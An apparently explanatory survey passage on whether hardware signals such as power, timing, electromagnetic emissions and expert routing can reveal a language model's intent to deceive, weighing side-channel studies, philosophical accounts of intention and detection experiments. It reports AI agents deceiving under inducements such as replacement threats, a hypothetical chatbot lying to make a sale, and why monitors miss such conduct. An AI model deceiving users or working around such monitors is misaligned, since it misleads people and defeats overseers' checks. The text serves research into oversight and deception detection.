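Wang's group concluded that such attacks "fundamentally undermine constant-time programming", because timing depends on the data even if a program uses only instructions that take a fixed number of cycles. Bernstein rejected this in *I'm writing software. What can I do to protect against timing attacks?* (2022). In his view, constant-time programming forbids any flow of information from secrets to timings. A processor whose speed depends on its power use violates that rule, so the leak does not show that the rule is wrong. On this view, programmers should make the number of cycles independent of secrets, and whoever configures the machine should keep the clock speed constant.

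The two sides agree about what the processor does but disagree about whether "constant-time" describes a program or the whole system that runs it. The SIKE programs were constant-time by the usual definition, which leaves out clock frequency, and they still leaked. They would not count as constant-time under Bernstein's definition, but a programmer alone cannot satisfy that definition.

A constant clock speed also has drawbacks. *Hertzbleed Attack*, the researchers' website, reports that disabling the processor's temporary speed boosts stopped the leak in their experiments, but that it makes computers much slower and doesn't always work. Intel and AMD had no plans to change their processors' built-in software. Cloudflare and Microsoft instead made their programs reject the dangerous messages, which made the affected step 5% slower in one program and 11% slower in the other. Cryptographers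 have since broken SIKE mathematically, but in May 2023 the researchers reported that the same effect leaks information from other cryptosystems and from GPU computations.

Premise 2 is false for an ordinary processor on either side's account. Bernstein's remedy, a constant clock speed, would make it true for an observer who measures only time. But power consumption would still depend on the numbers being processed, so an observer with a power meter would lose no information.

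### A secret state read on a fixed schedule

The GPU tests show that values affect power, but they do not show that power reveals anything meaningful about a text. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether it does in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*. They used Qwen3.5-2B, which has six ordinary attention layers and 18 layers that store context in a recurrent state. Each new token changes the numbers in this state but not its size, whereas the KV cache grows with every token.

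In one part of such a layer, the state is a matrix *S* with 128 rows and 128 columns. To read column *r*, the program calculates

*o*<sub>*r*</sub> = *c*<sub>1</sub>*S*<sub>1,*r*</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*S*<sub>2,*r*</sub> + … + *c*<sub>128</sub>*S*<sub>128,*r*</sub>

where the coefficients *c* come from the current token and the weights. This always takes 128 multiplications, whatever the state contains.

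Fu's group wrote conversations for invented people, each with one of four private conditions and one of four secret words. They ran the conversations through the model and saved the resulting states. Then they built a circuit for the calculation above on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, and measured its power while it read two columns. In the strictest version of the experiment, the coefficients, addresses and order of operations were the same for every person, and only the numbers in *S* differed. In a control, they replaced those numbers with public ones.

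The researchers trained classifiers on recordings for 384 people, used others to make design choices, and tested the result on 64 new people:

| What the classifier had to identify | Correct with the real state | Correct in the control | Expected by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private condition | 51 of 64 | 18 of 64 | 16 of 64 |
| Secret word | 42 of 64 | 15 of 64 | 16 of 64 |
| Both | 34 of 64 | 5 of 64 | 4 of 64 |

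These figures use the difference between real and control recordings. With the real recordings alone, the classifier still identified the condition for 49 people.

The condition takes two bits to specify. If the classifier's mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong answers, 51 correct answers out of 64 correspond to about 0.95 bits of information about the condition. The trace contains none, because it was the same for every person. This is a direct counterexample to premise 2, and Fu and colleagues conclude that a constant schedule does not protect a confidential state.

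But the circuit performed only a tiny part of the model's work, and the state was rounded to eight bits per number. The chip ran at 10 megahertz, over a hundred times slower than a modern GPU, and did one multiplication at a time. The test also took 6,400 recordings per person, including controls. Its target was a condition stated in a prompt, which is a different kind of target from a model's aim.

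The same study includes an experiment on an A100 in which premise 1 failed, so it is not further evidence of this kind. The experiment used a mixture-of-experts model, and an ordinary user account could read the GPU's total power. From these readings, the group estimated the ages of fictional online commenters with an average error of 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median. Each commenter's history affected which experts ran, and therefore how long the GPU was busy. The classifier used the time at which power dropped and ignored the power level.

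### Electromagnetic recordings of a dense model

Alhalawani and colleagues made the closest test of the argument, using a complete dense model on real hardware. They used their magnetic probe to record Llama-3.2-1B on a Raspberry Pi as the program multiplied the hidden state *h* by the vocabulary matrix *W*.

The group had the model produce each of 50 words related to health or privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression", about 2,400 times. They trained an image-recognition network on pictures of the recorded frequencies, and it identified the word in new recordings 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Hiding parts of the pictures showed that the useful signal came mainly from the middle of the multiplication, when the processor combined *W* with *h*. The weights and the order of operations were the same for every word, so the difference had to come from *h*.

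Other networks, given the raw recordings instead of pictures of their frequencies, were right only 5% to 7% of the time, even with over a billion parameters. A researcher who had tried only those networks would have concluded that the signal contained almost no information. So failing to detect deception in power data would be weak evidence that the data contain no sign of it.

A classifier trained on 50 words can only answer with one of those words. The group therefore trained another network to estimate all 2,048 numbers in *h*, multiplied the estimate by *W*, and ranked the entire vocabulary. For the 50 training words, the correct token ranked first 94.3% of the time. For 25 words that were not in the training data, the best version of the method ranked the correct token in the top 100 in 67.0% of cases, but almost never in the top five. The median rank was 54 out of 128,256. An earlier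 version responded to "clinic" with words like "doctor" and "patient", so the estimate can reflect a word's subject even when it doesn't identify the word.

The researchers also used the estimated hidden state to reconstruct the prompt. They recovered the key word in 88.7% of 1,024 cases, and the reconstructed prompts averaged 0.82 in similarity of meaning to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. But all the prompts were instructions to say two words, so there was little to recover besides the key word. When the method missed "sadness", for instance, it substituted "sleep" and got the rest of the instruction right.

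This is much closer to what a lie detector would need than a packet size or a running time, because *h* is part of the model's internal computation. But how much of *h* concerns anything except the next word? Alhalawani's group compared the true hidden states for 50 words and 17 prompts, using a measure on which identical directions score 1:

| Next word | Prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
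| Same | Different | 0.82 |
| Different | Same | 0.71 |
| Different | Different | 0.60 |

The next word influences the hidden state *h* most, but the prompt affects it too. In the capital city example, the engineer might use a probe to find out which city the model was about to name, but anyone can read that in the answer. To tell a lie from an honest mistake, the engineer would have to compare two runs that name the same wrong city and detect whatever difference remains in *h*. Nobody in this study tried that, and it would require an estimate that is accurate in the part of *h* that contributes least to choosing the word.

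### Two models that write the same text

If premise 2 holds, two dense models with the same architecture that write the same text produce the same record, provided the software takes no shortcuts. Value-dependent power removes this guarantee. The numbers *V* depend on the weights *θ* as well as the text *w*, so

*R* = *g*(*T*(*w*), *V*(*w*, *θ*))

and an honest and a deceptive model might draw different power while writing identical words. Alhalawani and colleagues cite two earlier studies that recovered the weights of neural networks from the electromagnetic emission of GPUs, one of them from the specialized units that perform matrix multiplication. Weights therefore do affect physical signals on this kind of hardware.

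However, a difference in power would not show that the models behave differently. Gregersen's group points out that engineers can rearrange the neurons in a layer without changing what the network computes, and hopes to use this to save energy. Two models could therefore give the same answer to every question and still draw different amounts of power. Training a model to write better poetry would also change its weights, which might change how much power it draws. An observer who had recorded the approved model's power on the same hardware could perhaps notice that someone had replaced the model, but would still have to find out why.

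### From a small board to a data center

Most of these experiments required a probe on the machine or access to its power readings. Operators can restrict those readings. Fu and colleagues recount that Linux developers restricted access to processor power data after researchers used it to recover encryption keys, and that NVIDIA has recommended turning off GPU telemetry in some shared and confidential systems. An overseer with the operator's cooperation would avoid this obstacle but still face the others.

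The two groups' recordings differed greatly in detail. Alhalawani's group took about 11 million measurements during a multiplication that lasted 22.5 milliseconds. Fu's group read the A100's power once every 20 milliseconds, which would give about one reading over a similar period. Telemetry that coarse may show when a GPU is busy, but it averages out nearly all information about the individual numbers in the computation.

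Training a classifier also requires many labeled examples from similar hardware. On the Raspberry Pi, accuracy on the 50 words was 66.1% with 100 recordings of each word and 89.0% with 250. The method that estimates the hidden state produced nothing useful with 250 and needed about 2,000 to reach its best result. Researchers can label words easily because they choose what the model says. It is much harder to collect thousands of examples of a model deceiving someone for its own reasons, along with honest answers that are otherwise the same.

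The conditions were also favorable because the Raspberry Pi ran at a fixed clock speed and an electrical signal from the program marked the start of the multiplication in each recording. Alhalawani and colleagues acknowledge that someone observing a real device would have to cope with changing clock speeds and differences between sessions. They expect GPUs to be harder because their clocks are faster and they do many operations at once. They also suggest defenses, including metal shielding and doing the multiplications in a random order.

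In a data center, batching may be the most serious difficulty. A commercial server usually handles many requests at once, and its power draw reflects the numbers from all of them. *PAGE404* (2026), which estimates the lengths of prompts and answers from delays in moving memory, assumes that the GPU handles one request at a time.

Suppose each of the other requests in a batch makes the power vary randomly and independently with standard deviation *σ*, and a lie changes the average power by *σ*/10. With *B* requests in total, the random variation has a standard deviation of *σ*√(*B* − 1). For the change to be twice the standard error, an observer who already knows the normal average has to average

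*N* = (2*σ*√(*B* − 1) / (*σ*/10))<sup>2</sup> = 400 (*B* − 1)

recordings of the same answer. That is 400 recordings for a batch of two and 12,400 for a batch of 32, even with a perfect instrument. The value *σ*/10 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the effect of a lie on power.

A model that lies to a user normally generates that answer only once. An overseer could replay the answer thousands of times on a machine with no other users, but that requires the text and the model's weights. Anyone who has both can compute the activations directly, without estimating them from power measurements.

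## What it means to detect a model's intent

Premise 4 is that the values a model computes contain information about what it intends. Philosophers disagree about what an intention is, and on some accounts the premise is false. Other things, such as the subject of a conversation or an instruction in the prompt, are also easy to mistake for intent.

### Five possible targets

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot on a language model. A customer who is about to go on a beach holiday asks whether a certain phone is waterproof. The product sheet in the model's prompt says it isn't, but the model answers, "Yes, this phone is waterproof." A monitor that flags this conversation could be responding to any of five things:

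| Target | In this conversation |
|---|---|
| The topic | Phones and water |
| The user's purpose | To find a phone for the beach |
| The instruction | The shop's prompt tells the model to sell as many phones as it can |
| The model's own aim | Perhaps to make the sale, or perhaps to please the customer |
| A false statement made to mislead | The model calls the phone waterproof so that the customer will believe it |

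A model's aim can match its instructions, but the model may also ignore an instruction or pursue an aim that nobody gave it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) therefore separates deception that researchers request from deception that arises without a request, for example in a simulated insider-trading case.

Studies do not always distinguish a model's intent from its instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) examines probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The choice of system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the subject matter of the training data explained 2.5%. The paper concludes that the probes detect kinds of deceptive intent, but a probe that detected only the model's instructions could produce the same result.

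A false statement isn't necessarily deceptive, and a statement like "Many people take this phone to the beach" might mislead a customer even if it is true. Smith and colleagues contrast strategic deception, which tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome, with simpler kinds of deception in animals. A stick insect fools predators without doing anything. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent misjudge the hand, and would play differently against someone who could see the cards. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player.

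Smith's group also found apparent lies that had other explanations. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to play a guard hiding a security breach from the president. It denied the breach but also described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, often gave a wrong answer to a user who claimed to be making a biological weapon, then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan. And when the group told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. The group thinks the prompt had changed what Gemini believed, in which case it was not lying.

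### Intention as a mental state

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something later, doing one thing with the intention of achieving another, and doing something intentionally. Most philosophers of action now explain all three in terms of a mental state of intending. One reason is that a person can intend to review a book before opening it, so the intention must exist apart from any action.

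This account also explains the difference between having a reason and acting on it. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson's observation that someone can have a reason for an action but do it for a different reason. The chatbot might be instructed to sell phones and still call this one waterproof only because it misread the product sheet. In Davidson's view, a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action.

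Even that is not enough, as another of Davidson's examples shows. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about what kind of cause would make an action intentional.

Michael Bratman's version of the account treats intentions as plans, which people tend to stick to without reconsidering and use to work out what to do next. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe deny that intention is a separate mental state. They hold that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it.

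If models have intentions of the kind Davidson and Bratman describe, those intentions presumably lie in the numbers the models compute. With *V* for all the numbers in a run and *I* for intent,

*I* = *h*(*V*)

for some function *h*. This is premise 4 at its strongest. Two dense models can have the same trace and different values of *V*, so equal traces can hide different intents.

Finding an aim among those numbers would not be enough to show intent. A chatbot that had misread the product sheet might also represent the goal of selling phones, since its prompt mentions that goal. An investigator would also have to show that the goal caused the false answer, and did so in the right way.

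### Intention as a pattern in behavior

People predict what others will do by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. On his account, a system has an intention to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as if it had one.

In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by phone. They can predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move, but countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see this, they have missed a real pattern. An engineer with a perfect record of every operation, voltage and activation in one run could miss a model's intent in the same way.

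This account has the advantage of applying the same standard to people, animals and machines, without anyone having to look inside them. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's position, explains that how well treating something as an agent predicts its behavior is an objective fact, even though there is no observer-independent fact about whether it is an agent. Intention is therefore not just a matter of opinion. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett concludes that some computers are undeniably intentional systems. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* calls the stance practically indispensable for evaluating language models by their behavior.

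Smith's group takes this approach too, but points out that a language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and many combinations of them fit the same behavior. If only the beliefs, the desires or the actions of an agent are unknown, an observer can often infer them from the other two. Animals want food and safety, for example, so their actions show something about their beliefs.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which gpt-oss-20b had to navigate a grid to a goal square. One version included a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Its moves in these runs fit two explanations: it had the key as a goal, or it had learned that keys in such puzzles are usually useful.

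The two accounts can also lead to different conclusions about the same system. Smith and colleagues imagine a huge table that lists a model's answer to every possible question. Since the table would give the same answers as the model, it would have the same intentions on a simple pattern account. But it contains no plan that causes the answers, and a detector that examined its inner workings would find none. Such a table would be far too large to exist in practice. A more realistic example is a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack, although no part of the program represents that attack. The program arrives at it each time through a fresh search for good moves.

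If intention is a pattern across situations, premise 4 is false, because the values from one run do not include what the model would do in other situations. The weights largely determine that behavior, but someone has to run the model in those situations to find out what it is. No instrument, however precise, can establish a model's intent from a single run alone. A record of one run can still be evidence of the pattern if earlier tests have shown that such records correlate with it.

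### What the model would do if the outcome were guaranteed

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent in a way that can be calculated. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

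In simplified notation, an agent that chooses *π* intends the outcomes *Y* if there is an alternative *π*′ such that

E[*U* | *π*] ≤ E[*U* | *π*′, with *Y* guaranteed]

where E[*U*] is the expected value to the agent and "guaranteed" means that *Y* turns out as it would have under *π*. No smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the condition, which keeps side effects out.

Suppose the chatbot assigns a value of 10 to a sale and a penalty of 1 to a false answer. The false answer always leads to a sale, while the honest answer does so a fifth of the time. The false answer then has an expected value of 9, and the honest one 2.

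| What is guaranteed | Value of the honest answer | Does the chatbot intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sale | 10 | Yes |
| The customer's belief that the phone is waterproof | 10, because the sale follows | Yes, as a means to the sale |
| Water damage to the customer's phone | 2 | No |

In this example the chatbot intends the false belief, so it fits the definition of strategic deception.

Researchers can't look up the value a real model places on a sale, so Ward's group adds a behavioral version, in which researchers fix an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. The group proves that the two versions agree for an idealized agent that makes the best choice no matter what the researchers change.

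They apply the behavioral version to an agent that learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. In another test, the group told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

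This test can separate aims from side effects without access to the model's internal values, but it works only if the change guarantees the outcome and affects nothing else. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognize what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

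This account also requires more than one run. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a method that scores a run for intention. If the score is middling, the method treats it as too little evidence, generates similar scenarios, and scores them together until it reaches a conclusion or a preset limit. The reruns of the agent that deleted a log file follow the same logic.

### The view that current models have no intentions

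*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models lack the attitudes that intentions require because of how they are trained and process information. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) disagrees that the outputs are meaningless but agrees that chatbots may well lack intentions. It notes that philosophers such as Bratman tie intentions to the way agents with limited reasoning make plans, whereas training pushes a chatbot toward whatever scores best with a reward model. That model reflects the combined preferences of many paid raters rather than the attitudes of the person in the conversation.

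*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a legal theory paper, concludes that generative models have no mental states that constitute intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes only that there is no strong evidence of such states.

On this view, premise 4 is false because there is no intent for the values to carry. The argument's conclusion would still be true, but only trivially, since no record can reveal an intent that does not exist. The shop would still have a chatbot that misleads customers, and could look for signs of that behavior without settling whether the chatbot intends to mislead them.

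The argument from planning is stronger for a chatbot that answers one question than for an agent that works for hours. An agent that writes a plan, keeps to it over hundreds of steps and works out how to do each part does much of what Bratman says intentions do. Whether it therefore has intentions depends on which account of intention is right.

### Two thought experiments

Two chatbots with the same architecture could receive the same prompt and both reply, "Yes, this phone is waterproof," one to make the sale and the other because it misread the product sheet. People can also do the same thing for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who moves their head may be agreeing or shaking off an insect.

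*Intention* (Thompson, 1998) recounts Anscombe's example of a shopper followed by a detective. The shopper's list of what to buy and the detective's list of what is in the basket may be identical. But if the list and the basket don't match, the shopper changes the basket, while the detective changes the list. Showing the chatbots the right line of the product sheet might distinguish them in a similar way. The one that made a mistake would probably correct itself, and the other might look for another way to sell the phone.

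The two chatbots must have different weights. If their weights, prompts and answers were all the same, their activations would be the same too, apart from rounding. They would also behave alike in every other situation. On any of the accounts above, they would then have the same intentions.

A chatbot might have the goal of selling the phone to three customers. It falsely tells the first that the phone is waterproof, and truthfully tells the second that many people take it to the beach. The third mentions a diving trip but doesn't ask about water, and the chatbot doesn't bring up water resistance. The goal is the same each time, but the answers differ in length, wording and truth, and the traces differ too. A monitor trained to recognize false statements would miss the second and third cases.

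### The comparison a study has to make

A study that claims to detect intent must compare runs that differ in the model's aim but are otherwise alike. If other things vary too, the detector may be responding to those instead:

| What the study should hold fixed | What the detector might otherwise detect |
|---|---|
| Topic | The subject of the conversation |
| Length of the prompt and answer | The number of tokens the model processes |
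| Wording of the prompt | The instruction or the user's purpose |
| Output | What the answer says, and whether it is true |

With *w* for the whole text and *R* for the record, the study has to show that

P(*I* | *R*, *w*) ≠ P(*I* | *w*)

Detecting intent from a record of runtime behavior is impossible for a dense model whose software takes no shortcuts, as long as premise 2 holds. It becomes possible if the record also reflects the model's activations, as power draw can, or if the model's routing depends on them.

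But a single model has the same activations each time it processes the same text, so its aim can't change unless something else does. Researchers can compare models with different weights on the same text or, less strictly, change a few words of the prompt. Either change could affect the runtime record for reasons unrelated to the aim, so the study also needs controls in which a similar change leaves the aim the same, such as a model trained to write better poetry.

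The researchers also need evidence of each model's aim from outside the record. For instance, they can fix the outcome and see whether the behavior changes. Finally, they have to test the detector on new tasks. If it works on conversations about phones but fails on conversations about insurance, it has probably learned something specific to the phone conversations.

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a comparison, with 1,532 pairs of tasks for AI agents. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts, files and tools, but one adds a reason or an opportunity to deceive, such as a threat of replacement for missing a deadline. The agent has the relevant facts, so ignorance is a poor explanation if it claims to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file does not exist.

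The pairs suit the study's aim, which was to measure how often agents deceive. But a detector that told the two versions apart might be detecting only the added words. Comparing honest and deceptive runs of the same version would remove that problem, but the agents' reports would then differ.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend testing detectors on text that looks deceptive but isn't meant to deceive anyone. Their examples include sarcasm, a game in which only wrong answers count, a medieval peasant with false beliefs about the world, and an actor rehearsing a liar's lines. Existing probes often flagged such text as deceptive.

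### A warning or an identification

A detector can be useful without identifying intent. Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of a model's behavior, evidence of that behavior's effects, and evidence of its cause. They think evidence of behavior can justify monitoring or further investigation, but that claims about intent require evidence of the cause, from experiments that change the suspected cause and rule out other explanations.

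Some critics would put precaution first. They point out that calls for more evidence delayed regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Gupta's group agrees that people should sometimes act on weak evidence, but objects to calling it strong.

The *DecepEval* results show how well a warning could work without detecting intent at all. On tasks that involved reporting the results of tools, GPT 5.6-Sol deceived in 2.2% of the neutral versions and 36.8% of the versions with an inducement. Suppose a monitor can detect only whether an inducement is present, and flags every run that has one. If both versions are equally common, it catches

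36.8 / (36.8 + 2.2) ≈ 94%

of the deceptive runs. For an overseer deciding which reports to check by hand, that would be a valuable warning. But the monitor would also flag the 63.2% of runs in which the model had an inducement and did not deceive, and it could not tell them from the others.

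## Experiments that infer purpose from hardware signals

Researchers have used hardware signals to work out what kind of program a chip is running, whether someone has tampered with an image, whether a user's request is harmful, and which hidden instruction an agent has received. These targets get gradually closer to purpose, but none is an aim a model formed on its own.

### Training a model or running one

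Some proposals for governing AI would restrict training large models but not running existing ones, so an inspector would have to tell the two apart. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether this can be done with nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs report once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to data-center hardware. The GPU was training a model in 867 runs, running one in 352, and doing something else, such as mining cryptocurrency or rendering video, in 185.

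Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly identified whether a GPU was training 98.2% of the time over the whole corpus. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. They kept each run's readings entirely in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier could not succeed by recognizing a run it had already seen. They also tested it on each of the nine GPU models after training it only on data from the other eight. On undisguised work, it was still right more than 99% of the time for every GPU model.

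Training is easy to recognize because it runs a different program from ordinary use. After each forward pass, the program runs a backward pass to compute how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. It then updates the weights. Processing a given number of tokens therefore takes about three times as much energy in training as in ordinary use.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* describes a similar experiment with a current probe around a GPU's power cable. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. The most recognizable part of training was the weight update, when the GPU spends much of its time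 waiting for memory and its power briefly dips. The classifier used only features that don't depend on the overall size of the signal, so it could not rely on how much current the GPU drew. But all the recordings came from a single GPU. Both studies found that detection was weaker against some operators who deliberately disguised their training.

A newer method needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from one GPU running a small transformer with 168 million parameters. The detector learned the GPU's normal current patterns during prefill, decode and idle periods, and flagged anything different. To avoid reacting to a single odd reading, it raised an alarm only if it flagged three of five consecutive windows. On the test day, it caught all 188 periods of training mixed in with permitted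 work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work alone.

This method detects unfamiliar work, whether or not it is forbidden. When Kimpson gave the detector only recordings of decode, its alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle.

These results don't conflict with the argument from fixed-shape computation. Premise 1 is about runs of the same program on different inputs, while training and ordinary use are different programs with different traces. A cryptographer would count the choice of program as public. An observer who knows that a GPU is training also still knows little about why. Some of Kimpson's training runs discarded every weight update, so the GPU did the arithmetic of training without changing the model.

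### Altered images in small networks

An input designed to fool a network is harder to detect, because the program stays the same. An adversarial image, for example, contains small changes that make a network misclassify it. Most image-recognition networks have a fixed shape, as a dense transformer does, so unless the software takes shortcuts, only a signal that reflects the numbers in the computation can reveal that an image is adversarial. These experiments therefore test premise 2.

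*A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2023) reports an early experiment, which tested a detector called UniGuard on 400 small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The networks ran on an FPGA, and a sensor on the same chip measured small drops in voltage. UniGuard had to sort inputs into four groups: ordinary images, adversarial images, images containing a hidden trigger that the network had learned to respond to, and queries meant to copy the network.

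The detector chose the right group 87.9% of the time. It often confused adversarial images with copying queries, and some copying attacks use adversarial methods to make their queries. When the researchers counted those two groups as one, accuracy rose to 94.0%. In tests on attacks that were not in the training data, the detector caught 83.1% of images with a new kind of trigger but only 62.6% of the new adversarial images and copying queries, so it had partly learned to recognize particular attacks.

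The results don't show that the detector detected intent to steal the network. Many of the copying queries were pictures of clothing or everyday objects, sent to a network meant for handwritten digits, and someone who uploaded the wrong picture by accident would have produced the same signal. Yan and colleagues also did not test images with harmless changes, such as random noise, so it is unclear whether the detector responds to attacks or to anything unusual.

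Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia (2025), in *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters*, propose building special counters into AI chips. Their system, SAMURAI, detected adversarial images with about 97% accuracy on three standard image networks. The counters record operations, but also the share of zeros among a layer's activations, the average, largest and smallest activations, and the entropy of the network's output. In a network with a fixed shape, each layer performs the same number of operations for every image, so that number cannot help the detector. The useful information must have come almost entirely from the activations, so SAMURAI is closer to a tool for reading a network's internal values than to a timing or power monitor.

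Rahaman and colleagues tested only one attack, DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that pushes an image across the boundary between two answers. For an image just past the boundary, the network probably gives the two answers nearly equal probabilities, which would raise the output's entropy. A naturally ambiguous photograph might produce the same counter readings.

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) reports the strongest results of this kind. Paul and Zuzak ran three very small networks on two kinds of microcontroller, the simple processors found in household devices, and measured the power each one drew. Their method models normal power use from ordinary inputs, without any examples of attacks, then applies a statistical test to each new input. In 318,400 tests with three methods of making adversarial images, it missed 40 adversarial inputs and raised no false alarms.

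Unless the software branched on the activations, as Torch once did, these networks performed the same operations for every input. The difference in power must then have come from the numbers being processed, and premise 2 was false. But the difference was small. In one demonstration, the researchers could see a difference between ordinary and adversarial images only after averaging 150 recordings of each kind. The microcontrollers also processed one input at a time, which avoids the problem of batching.

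An adversarial image may be easier to detect than a lie because the image pushes the network into unusual activations, while a fluent lie could consist of words the model has produced many times before. *ClawGuard* (2026) studies language-model agents instead of images and uses electromagnetic emissions to detect when someone has hijacked an agent's workflow.

### Harmful requests

*RouteScan* has a more ambitious goal, detecting whether a user is asking a language model for something harmful. It is meant for auditors who are not allowed to read the prompts or answers. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which the text determines how many tokens each expert processes.

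During prefill, the method records how many GPU threads each expert uses. It converts these counts into shares of each layer's total, so a long prompt does not stand out just because it causes more work. It also calculates how widely each layer spreads the work among its experts. A linear classifier then scores the request.

The researchers tested four open models on two types of GPU, using harmful prompts from public benchmarks. They paired each harmful prompt with a benign one made by replacing only the harmful words. They kept all versions of a prompt together in either the training or the test data, and each test used a benchmark absent from the training data. The AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one, ranged from 0.919 to 0.999 across the tests. In the test with the lowest AUROC, the classifier labeled 84.6% of the prompts correctly.

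Both prompts in a pair have the same style, so a classifier that recognized only the style of a benchmark question would do no better than chance. But the prompts still differ in their keywords. For example, changing "How can I poison my neighbor's dog?" to "How can I feed my neighbor's dog?" would change both the user's purpose and a word, so a classifier could get both prompts right by detecting the effect of "poison" on the routing. Testing on a new benchmark doesn't solve this problem, since collections of harmful prompts tend to mention the same things, such as weapons, drugs and malicious software.

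Research on routing leaves this explanation open. *OpenMoE* (2024) found that routing in its model depended mostly on the token itself and hardly at all on the context, while *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks.

Detectors that read a model's hidden states can misjudge prompts because of their wording. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained such detectors to recognize malicious prompts, and they were over 98% accurate on prompts from the collections used for training. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95%. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The detectors correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers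 also reworded the harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the detectors had been relying heavily on phrasing. They also relied on individual words, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

*RouteScan* may not share these weaknesses. Its classifier learned from pairs with the same phrasing, which should stop it from relying on phrasing alone, and it held up much better on new benchmarks than the detectors Wang and colleagues tested. But the pairs do nothing to stop it from relying on alarming words.

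Two further tests would help separate purpose from vocabulary. The first would give a word-counting classifier the same prompts. If it did as well as the thread counts, there would be no reason to think the thread counts reflected anything beyond vocabulary. The second would include harmless prompts with alarming words and harmful prompts with ordinary ones, such as a stalker's request for help finding where a former partner now lives.

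The method also separated jailbreaks with disguised harmful requests from benign prompts, with an AUROC of at least 0.954 even for kinds of disguise that were not in its training data. However, the benign prompts had no disguise, so the classifier might have been detecting the disguise, which could add a great deal of unusual text, rather than the harmful request inside it. A better control would put harmless requests in the same disguises.

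Another part of the study shows how much the choice of test can matter. To find out what an auditor could learn about users' private lives, the researchers tried to infer medical details from the thread counts, using invented patient records. They could not recover any exact names, dates or conditions. A classifier trained to tell whether a case was severe reached an AUROC of 0.765, but this fell to 0.448, slightly worse than guessing, on a type of scenario that was not in the training data. The classifier had apparently learned which scenarios usually involved severe cases. Whether a case involved cancer was still somewhat detectable on new scenarios, with an AUROC of 0.746, so the thread counts do contain some information about a prompt's subject.

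Even a classifier that passed every test would classify only the prompt. If a toxicology student and a poisoner typed exactly the same question, no record of the routing could distinguish them. The method also measures only prefill, so it can't reveal the model's own conduct: the record is the same whether the model goes on to help with the request or refuses.

### A hidden approval rule

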